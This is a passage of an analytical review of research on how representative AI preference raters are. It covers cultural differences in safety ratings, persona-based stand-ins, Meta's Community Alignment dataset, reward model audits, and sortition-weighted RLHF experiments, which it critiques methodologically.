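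Saakyan and colleagues' second, more damaging result is that a rater's cultural zone helped to predict safety ratings in six datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey. So two people who match on the standard traits but come from different zones tend to rate differently, and an analyst who transports American ratings to another region using only those traits should expect a biased answer. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without enough cultural variety among raters, developers would label roughly 10% of items as safe when people from some cultural background consider them unsafe.

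The traits that matter also change with the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their method to D3, in which over 4,000 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Raters in most regions shared a view particular to their region, and age mattered too. An analyst therefore can't assume that the effect modifiers from DICES will apply to other datasets.

DICES-990 would allow a direct test, because Americans and Indians rated the same conversations. An analyst could weight the American ratings to match the Indian raters' age, gender and education, then compare the estimate with the Indian raters' own ratings. A large gap would show that adjusting for these traits is not enough, while a small one would be encouraging only for these two pools of paid raters.

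### Personas as stand-ins for missing raters

Guerdan and colleagues' results support using personas as an aid to estimation. They asked four language models to play DICES raters, and the models' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the human ratings, from 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. With all four models, the doubly robust estimator had better coverage than RePPI. Several of these real personas worked about as well as the artificial ones in the main experiments, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings.

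The poor score for "persona ratings alone" shouldn't count against real personas, because Guerdan and colleagues used artificial persona ratings in the main experiments. They made these by adding errors to the "human" ratings, including a constant shift of a tenth of the scale. That shift, about 10 points on PRISM and 0.3 on DICES, accounts for nearly all of the error in the table.

Saakyan and colleagues offer better evidence against replacing human raters with models. They found that neither reasoning models nor models fine-tuned for the task could reliably reproduce the judgements of raters from different cultures. However, fine-tuned models could help identify the items on which cultures disagree. This is useful because a developer could then spend a limited budget on human ratings for those items.

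Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that a model's agreement with human raters depends on which traits the prompt names. On toxicity, the model Mistral did best when the prompt named only LGBTQ status and political affiliation, which raised its agreement from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, adding race alone lowered one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and another's from 0.244 to 0.101.

The strength of a trait's influence on the human ratings did not predict whether naming it would help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that naming a trait helps more when its subgroups respond to the same words in similar ways, and that personas work poorly when subgroups respond in opposite ways. If so, personas may be least reliable where groups disagree most, which is also where missing raters matter most. All the models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so these findings may not hold for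 the strongest models.

When personas helped at all, those with only a few traits usually did best. The doubly robust estimator's weights and outcome model must include every trait that affects ratings and differs between source and target, but the persona prompt can use a different list and may need to leave most of those traits out. An analyst can therefore try several prompts and keep the one that best predicts real ratings from people the model has not seen.

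That check is impossible for a group with no raters. In the example with 100 raters, suppose all of group B had dropped out and the 40% prediction for them came from a persona. The second term would then include nobody from group B, so it could not correct the prediction. The estimate would stay at 35%, with a calculated 95% interval of roughly 30% to 40%, although the truth is 50%. The ten people from group B who answered in the original example made the interval much wider, but they also corrected the estimate.

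## Community Alignment: preferences the offered answers cannot reveal

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, so even a perfectly representative pool of raters can fail to reveal what people want. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and 60 of 100 raters would most like a reply that draws on their faith. If every candidate reply is secular, those 60 will pick the secular one they like best, and the dataset won't show that they wanted something else. Similarly, a clinical trial that compares two doses of a drug but has no surgery arm can't show how well surgery works, even if its patients represent everyone with the disease.

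The Bradley-Terry formula shows why reweighting the raters can't help. Suppose an answer's reward is a sum of its features *f_k*, such as how long or how religious it is, each multiplied by a weight β_k. Then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\big[f_k(y_w) - f_k(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

If the two answers in every pair are equally religious, the difference for that feature is always zero and β_k has no effect on the result. A strong taste for religious answers then fits the data exactly as well as a strong distaste for them. A preference dataset therefore needs pairs of answers that differ on the features being studied, as well as the kinds of people that overlap requires.

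### A survey in five countries

Researchers at Meta looked for this problem in ordinary chatbot use. For the survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched it on race. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked their favorite of four short answers to each. The answers were in the participants' own language, which in India meant Hindi or English.

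Most of the prompts tested one of two value dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other goes from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. For each prompt, the researchers selected an answer from each end of a dimension and a balanced one. The fourth answer was the default from Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's own models.

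People's choices varied widely within every country, but the two dimensions did not separate the countries. 21 models also answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed. In English, almost all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers, and their scores matched only 41% of people's. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may differ.

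The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models did. It is easy to misread because each person's score rests on very few choices. Each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension. The main analysis dropped every prompt on which the participant had picked the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, leaving about three choices per dimension. Someone who made those three choices at random among the other three answers would score at or above the midpoint on both dimensions about 40% of the time. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, people with no consistent values would produce a figure close to 41%. Comparing one half of each person's choices with the other half would show how much of the variation in scores is stable.

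Participants in all five countries chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected by chance: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers reasonably excluded it because it usually duplicated the secular-rational or self-expressive option. But the full results suggest that many people are content with what models already write, more so in the US than in India.

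### Asking for four different answers at once

The evidence about the models' answers is stronger, because it doesn't depend on people's scores. Developers usually produce candidate answers by temperature sampling, in which a model answers the same prompt several times with some randomness in its choice of words. In the Meta study, only 15% of sets of four answers made this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. More randomness did not reliably help. GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, each time with a version of "Of course! What's on your mind?"

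Collecting more answers is an inefficient remedy. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four independent answers has a 15% chance of including at least one, and it would take about 23 answers to raise that chance to 60%.

The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked the model in a single prompt for four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes all four together, so it can make each one different from those before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's new answers suggested talking through the task, and another defended slowing down.

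Other work supports using prompts to diversify models' answers, but weakens some of the evidence that the answers are alike to begin with. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a separate claim that models' open-ended answers are strikingly alike. That claim relied on treating two answers as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also exceeded 0.8. This criticism doesn't apply directly to Meta's study, which classified the values in each answer. The paper also found that prompting reliably increases measured diversity.

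### What a model could then learn

Meta's researchers tested whether varied answers matter for training by simulating a rater with a known preference. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and attached three different sets of candidate answers. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always favored one value, then trained models on these choices. They also used GPT-4o to judge how often each tuned model expressed that value more than the original model did. The table gives results for a small Llama model tuned with DPO. A rate of 50% means training changed nothing.

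| Value the rater favored | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model with the right instruction beat 21 models without it, which suggests that adding more models may not necessarily add more viewpoints. The paper calls training on ordinary answers a failure, which overstates the result for self-expression. It also reports improvements across the board, but when the researchers showed the small model examples of survival-oriented choices instead of retraining it, diverse answers gave 43% and PRISM's original answers gave 49%.

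Using GPT-4o as both rater and examiner is reasonable because the experiment tested whether training could recover a preference known to be present. But the experiment used no human preferences and covered only two dimensions. The researchers consider the benefit of their method less firmly established than the weakness of ordinary sampling.

### What raters can show and what they do show

Meta then used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which makes raters easier to compare than in PRISM. The median rater supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

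*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether such a dataset has the variety its makers wanted. (Milli also worked on Community Alignment.) The paper separates measurable preferences, the ways the offered answers differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict raters' choices.

The method turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a check on new pairs discards descriptions that don't fit. These steps don't need the raters' choices, so a developer can find out what a dataset could measure before paying anyone to rate it. A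 regression then estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to talk about their values. The answers PRISM offered them differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM's raters could therefore show that they disliked evasive answers about abortion, but had less chance to show which substantive answer they preferred.

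But asking for variety can produce answers that lose because they are off-topic. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, probably because the subject was often irrelevant. For example, when someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. The raters were probably not hostile to the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the center or on the left, according to Movva and colleagues. A reward model trained on such choices might learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. Raters therefore need a good, relevant answer for each viewpoint.

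The method also showed that datasets can contradict each other. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpful and harmless assistants, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets for training, so these preferences could partly cancel out or change the model's behavior in ways the developers didn't intend.

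The two groups of raters may disagree because of their situations rather than their morals. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own requests, so someone who has just asked for an explicit story has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal, while a paid rater comparing answers for a developer does not. Even so, a developer who trains on Arena votes also trains on this dislike of refusals. A reward model trained on the votes picked the safest of four answers in only 9% of test cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. After Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices that most strongly reflected this dislike, the figure rose to 46%, with no clear loss elsewhere. That correction replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, which may be right for safety, but the developer should state it openly.

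### Auditing Community Alignment's raters

Community Alignment's 3,603 raters are a separate group from the 15,000 people in the survey. They came from a data-labelling vendor, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Meta aimed to match each country's users of generative AI, a younger group than the general population, so the dataset would not have been nationally representative even if recruitment had met that target perfectly.

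The five countries contain about a quarter of the world's people, and none is in Africa or East Asia. All raters, even those working in Hindi, needed some English to read the instructions and explain some of their choices. Most Indians do not speak English, so they could not take part. The vendor and Meta's auditors also removed over 350 raters for failing quality checks. Some of these checks graded the English explanations, which may have counted against careful raters who wrote English poorly.

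| | India | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,192 | 505 | 672 |
| Women | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 74% | 45% | 42% |
| Aged 55 or over | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Completed a degree or other post-secondary course | 82% | 77% | 77% |

The participation-to-prevalence ratio for Indian women is 0.6, measured against a target of half women. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. As a result, some who wanted to take part finished late or not at all, which a better tool could have prevented.

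Meta ran a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups, then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. The subset is within five percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except for over-55s in France and Italy, where it is off by five to ten points. The researchers gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative. An analyst could still weight by education, because the dataset includes about 178 Indians with at most a secondary education, though all of them speak some English.

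The prompts that Meta supplied also leave out important subjects, because its researchers told the model that drafted them to avoid politics, health, misinformation and human rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but few people would then have judged the same answers. Many of the subjects people disagree about most are therefore missing from the supplied prompts, which are the part of the dataset best suited to studying disagreement.

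### Filling gaps by language and country

Other projects cover some of the missing languages. French made up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's model arena, which has gathered several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions and is expanding to other countries, starting with Denmark. Other datasets are smaller. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combined the training data from two datasets rated by native speakers, which gave 4,885 examples in 14 languages, or about 350 per language. Language also doesn't reliably indicate place, since 13% of the questions about regional knowledge were not in the local language.

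Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They asked participants to state which values should take priority in a situation, because people choosing between two answers respond to the writing as well as the values. This also avoids part of the missing-answer problem, since people can name a priority that no model offered. PRISM's open-ended question, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, has the same advantage. But participants in the Asian study answered only questions on which they expected their culture to differ from others, so the results probably exaggerate how much cultures differ in everyday use.

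*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers more countries by using existing survey responses instead of asking raters. The responses come from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face and in widely spoken local languages. *PLURAL* uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, including China, Zimbabwe and Kazakhstan, selected to match the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each of 41 groups of survey questions, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one answer that fitted the person's survey responses and one that opposed them. Other prompts then expanded the answers. This procedure gives at most 410,000 examples, although the paper reports roughly 500,000.

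Because the two answers always disagree about a value, the missing-answer problem largely disappears. The survey also reached people whom an online rating task in English would exclude. But no respondent saw the answers, so each "preference" is a language model's guess about what that person would choose. In a manual check of 50 examples, 98% were consistent with the survey responses, but the check could not show whether the respondents would have liked the answers. All the examples are also in English.

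Agarwal and colleagues tuned a separate model for each of five countries and compared each model's answers with its country's scores on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, an older survey of managers. Tuning reduced the average error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). With equal amounts of data, examples based on the survey reduced the error for India by 18%, while examples based on invented Indian personas reduced it by 7%, so real survey responses added information that the language model did not supply by itself.

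They also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values.

| PLURAL's model preferred over | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| A model tuned on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested |

Neither Brazilian result differs clearly from chance. The comparison also favors PLURAL somewhat, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the models' automatic scores differed most, and because Community Alignment records what individuals like, which may not be typical of their country. The judges were also a skewed group, since 53 of the 68 Indians were men and 52 were under 30.

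Tuning also erased most of the differences between countries. The five tuned models differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries' GLOBE scores did. Training on only the preferred answers raised this to as much as 30%, so the training method was partly responsible for the loss. A single model per country can also hide disagreements within that country, which in Meta's survey were much larger than the differences between countries.

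The bigger doubt is whether answers to a values survey predict what people want from a chatbot. In Meta's survey, dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them on everyday prompts. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted their priorities in specific situations. PLURAL's dilemmas are more value-laden than Meta's prompts, so survey answers may predict preferences better there. Agarwal and colleagues asked their judges which answer fitted their own values, but left out the results because the sample was too small to represent a country.

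## Whether changing the raters changes the model

Gaps in a rater pool matter to users only if they affect the finished model. Some researchers look for this effect by auditing existing reward models to see whose preferences they predict best. Others retrain the same model on different raters' choices. Retraining gives much better evidence about cause, but few teams have tried it, and their experiments are small.

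### Two audits of reward models

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM to audit nine public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A PRISM participant who scores four answers to a prompt has in effect ranked them. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and counted how often a reward model preferred the same answer as the participant. For each characteristic, they calculated this agreement rate by group and took the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The table shows the average gap across the nine models for six of the nine characteristics in the audit.

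| Characteristic | Average gap (percentage points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The large gap for religion compares the highest and lowest of about ten groups, some of them tiny. PRISM's five Hindu participants would supply only around 200 pairs, which gives their agreement rate a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could easily put such a group at the top or bottom. The gaps for location and ethnicity were statistically significant for at least eight of the nine models, but the tests treated every pair as independent even though a typical participant supplied around 40 of them.

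Even a real gap between groups is hard to interpret. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and a group that asks more questions where one answer is clearly better will agree more with almost any reward model. A group whose members score answers more consistently will also agree more. Differences in consistency may explain part of the gap between people with different levels of English proficiency, since people who struggle with a text probably rate it more erratically.

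In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a resident of Asia scored about as well as those written as a European, which the researchers link to the many data labelers in Asia. But answers written as an Asian person scored below those written as a white or Black person, which this explanation doesn't predict. And because AI wrote all the answers, a low score might reflect a stereotype or a clumsy style more than the group's actual views.

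The researchers also shrank the gaps without new raters by retraining two reward models to give similar scores to answers written for different groups. The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. But the second model's score on a standard test of difficult chat comparisons dropped from 84.9 to 73.9. A smaller gap also isn't always an improvement, since a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap.

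*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores to percentages and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (identical).

The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group did. In a similar test with PRISM, the match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions (1 would mean identical orders). The models tended to match Southerners, people with less education and people on low incomes best. They matched some religious groups and people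 at the political extremes worst.

That order would be odd if raters simply passed on their own opinions, because the rater pools with good records, such as PRISM's, are highly educated. The order may instead arise because some reward models give every answer to a survey question a similar score. Such a model's percentages will be nearly equal, so it will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. For example, if one group splits 55% to 45% on a yes-or-no question and another splits 85% to 15%, a model at 50% each matches the first group at 0.95 and the second at 0.65. All such models would rank the groups in the same order, with the most united groups last. Scoring a hypothetical model that always splits its answers evenly would show how much of the pattern this explains.

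Elle also tried telling the models which demographic group to answer for. This usually made the match with that group slightly worse.

### Other causes of a skewed reward model

Neither audit linked the gaps to records of who had rated the training data, so the raters are only one possible cause. A developer's instructions or a narrow choice of candidate answers can also skew the data. Some developers get their labels from another AI model, which may itself be skewed. Every reward model also starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, which may contribute to the gaps.

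Li and colleagues point out that two of their reward models share a base model, Mistral 7B, but differ in how evenly they treat groups. Averaged over the nine characteristics, the gap between groups was 6.4 points for one model and 5.1 for the other. The preference data probably caused this difference, but preference datasets differ in their prompts and candidate answers as well as their raters.

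Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the base model. They had ten leading reward models score various one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

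The difference was already present before any rater had compared two answers. Under DPO, the implicit reward depends on how much tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The researchers applied the same idea to two untuned-by-them models, as if someone had turned Gemma into Llama, and asked which words that imaginary tuning had rewarded. If *p* is Gemma's probability for a word and *q* is Llama's, the word's score is

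$$
\frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q-\log p\big)
$$

Without the first factor, words that neither model would ever use could dominate. "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Preference data reduced this difference but often didn't remove it. Christian and colleagues trained a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000.

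So two reward models can reward different values even when they are trained on the same people's ratings of the same answers. The test covers only very short answers, and a preference for the word "Freedom" may have little effect on a longer reply, such as one about tax returns. Training on the shared data also narrowed the gap between the two models, which shows that preference data has some influence. Measuring the raters' influence requires the opposite experiment, with one base model and different raters.

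### Men's ratings, women's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale. All the answers came from a shared pool of 1,761 and responded to prompts about gender, so no group chose its own topics.

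The researchers then tuned models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o mini score the results. They also varied how they processed the ratings while keeping all the raters.

| Change in the training data | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
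| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |

Changing the raters changed the models by a small and fairly consistent amount. Tuning on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference in toxicity between tuning on men's ratings and tuning on women's was about a seventh of that. Replacing everyone's ratings with a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as replacing men's ratings with women's.

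Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information, which a majority vote discards. The smaller reduction in toxicity under a majority vote probably comes mainly from the voting itself, rather than from cutting about three labels per answer to one. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

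"Higher emotional awareness" here means a higher score from GPT-4o mini. Black and conservative participants had rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness than white and liberal participants had. Black and conservative participants may have a different idea of what emotional awareness is, and they did not judge the models tuned on their own ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether its scores fit one group's standards better than another's.

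### Drawing a panel by lot

Comparing two groups doesn't show whether a *representative* set of raters produces a model that suits the public better. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* is the most direct test so far. It retrained Llama models on PRISM and borrowed sortition, the method organisers use to choose members of a citizens' assembly. The organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender, then draw one panel by lottery from all the possible panels that meet the quotas.

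A rater's inclusion probability, π, is the chance that the lottery puts that rater on the panel. This chance differs between raters. If few older people volunteer, for example, the lottery has to give each of them a higher π to fill their quota. The researchers used a version of the lottery called leximin, which makes the lowest π as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

They used the lottery in two ways. Hard Panel draws a single panel and trains only on its members' choices. Soft Panel keeps the whole pool and weights each rater by π. Both average over each rater's comparisons first, so people who rated more answers don't have more influence.

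The two versions are equivalent on average. Let *L_i* be the training loss on rater *i*'s choices, which measures how badly a model predicts them, and let *k* be the number of people on a panel *S*. Then

$$
E_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\Big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}
$$

The first step holds because rater *i* appears in a share π_i of the panels the lottery might draw. The second holds because the inclusion probabilities always add up to the panel's size.

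For example, a pool might have three raters from group A and one from group B, with a panel that needs one from each. The group B rater is always on the panel, so their π is 1, and each group A rater has a π of 1/3. The weighted version gives the group B rater half the total weight and each group A rater a sixth. Post-stratification to a population that is half A and half B would give the same weights.

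The equation describes the loss of a given model, averaged over every possible panel. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained on one panel will behave like a model trained with the weights.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

To judge which model best suited the American public, the researchers used the results of Collective Constitutional AI as a statement of what that public wants. In this 2023 project, about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organisers turned into a "constitution" of 75 clauses. The constitution is an independent standard because none of it came from PRISM's raters.

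GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in total. Five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers, presented in random order, from best to worst five times. A model's score in the table is the average number of other models ranked below it, from 0 to 4. The researchers gave every tuned model the same number of training steps, which determined the number of passes through the training data.

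| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's census-matched US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on the full, unweighted pool, the one-panel model won 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and the weighted model won 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The ranking was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

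### Did the panel win because it was representative?

The researchers think so, but the equivalence of the two versions is a reason for doubt. If matching the population were all that mattered, the weighted model should do about as well as a typical panel, perhaps better, because it uses ten times as many comparisons and doesn't depend on a single draw. But against the full pool, the weighted model scored two percentage points above an even split, while the panel scored almost twelve above. So most of the panel's advantage probably came from something else.

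The number of passes over the data is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers equalised the training steps by drawing repeatedly from the smaller datasets, so the one-panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-pool model twice. The models' scores closely follow the number of passes. The team started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to hold a conversation. Repeated training on a small set of examples might make such a model better at answering questions, whoever rated the examples.

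The researchers checked part of this. The smaller datasets had changed the model's parameters more, so they retrained with fewer steps until the changes were about equal. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the US sample shrank only slightly. Even then, the one-panel model made about 12 passes through its data.

A better control would be 145 raters drawn from PRISM purely at random, with the same number of training steps. None of the five conditions provides this. If a random panel also won about 60% of its comparisons with the full pool, the quotas would not explain the result.

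The panel met US quotas on seven characteristics, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the British one. A British pensioner can fill a quota for older people without sharing American views. The one-panel model still won 57.6% of the time against the model trained on PRISM's own US sample, which consists entirely of people in the US. The researchers suggest that leximin may cover rare combinations of characteristics better, but the result would also make sense if nationality had little effect on the scores.

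The confidence intervals allow for variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, but not for which 145 people the lottery picked or for random variation between training runs. The team drew only one panel and appears to have used it for all three model sizes. Drawing ten panels and training a model on each would be a much stronger test.

It's also unclear how well the measure captures closeness to Americans. Rules that win broad support in a vote may mostly describe qualities that people anywhere would want, so a generally more capable model would score well on all of them. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings agreed well with one another, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way. Scoring the same models against a constitution from another country would be a useful check. If the panel's lead didn't shrink, that lead would have little to do with matching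 the US population.

The weighted model's small win is in some ways better evidence. It used the same comparisons and number of passes as the full-pool model, so the main difference was the weights. But it also counted every rater equally before applying the weights, which may explain some of the gain. Answer length could also account for part of a two-point effect, since the longer answer won 53.7% of the time across all the comparisons. The gain was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, but that model came from a different release of Llama.

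In further tests, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* varied the panel size and the weights, added a second preference dataset, and concluded that correction by sortition is useful but depends on the dataset. The single panel did best on PRISM, while weighting was more competitive where drawing a panel meant discarding a lot of better data. That fits the usual trade-off in weighting a trial, where a closer match to the population reduces precision. Small panels' success on PRISM is therefore not a reason for a developer to discard most of another dataset.

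### Raters from four countries

If raters pass on their general outlook, a model trained on one country's raters might pick up that country's opinions even on subjects the training data never mentions. Researchers at Stanford tested this with PRISM. They tuned four copies of a very small Qwen model, each on about 600 comparisons by raters from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico), using only conversations in which participants were free to choose the topic. Then they compared how the models and people in each country answered international opinion surveys.

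The four models showed no reliable sign of moving towards their own raters' countries. Each model's match with its raters' country, minus its average match with the other three, was +0.022 for the US model, +0.021 for the UK, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile, and every confidence interval included zero.

Even the pattern of pluses and minuses is probably misleading. All four models matched American and British opinions at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinions at 0.70 to 0.72. Four identical models with those scores would produce nearly the same results, because any of them would score high on its "own" country if that country was the US and low if it was Chile. It is better to compare the models on the same country's opinions, and the UK model matched Chilean opinions very slightly better than the Chilean model did.

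The US and UK models differed somewhat in style. The US model used more colons, for example, and the UK model wrote more questions. But only 3 of 22 features differed reliably, and all three differences were small. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "US" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because the US model had written slightly more of the texts.

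This is only weak evidence that raters' opinions don't spread. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons is far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to make two base models converge. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a few hundred local raters to give a model local opinions.

### Why a representative pool can still miss the average

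*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if a developer's raters matched the target population in every way, training on their pooled choices could still favor an answer that isn't the best on average.

In one of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths. The table gives each group's reward for each length.

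| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but it narrowly wins the vote. Groups 1 and 3 prefer medium to short by one point, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose it 73% of the time. Group 2 prefers short by three points and chooses medium only 5% of the time. Overall, medium beats short by 50.3% to 49.7%, and it beats long by the same margin. A preference three times as strong moves the choice rate only about twice as far from 50%, so two mild preferences can outweigh a strong one. Pooled training follows the Borda count, which depends on these choice rates, so it ranks medium first.

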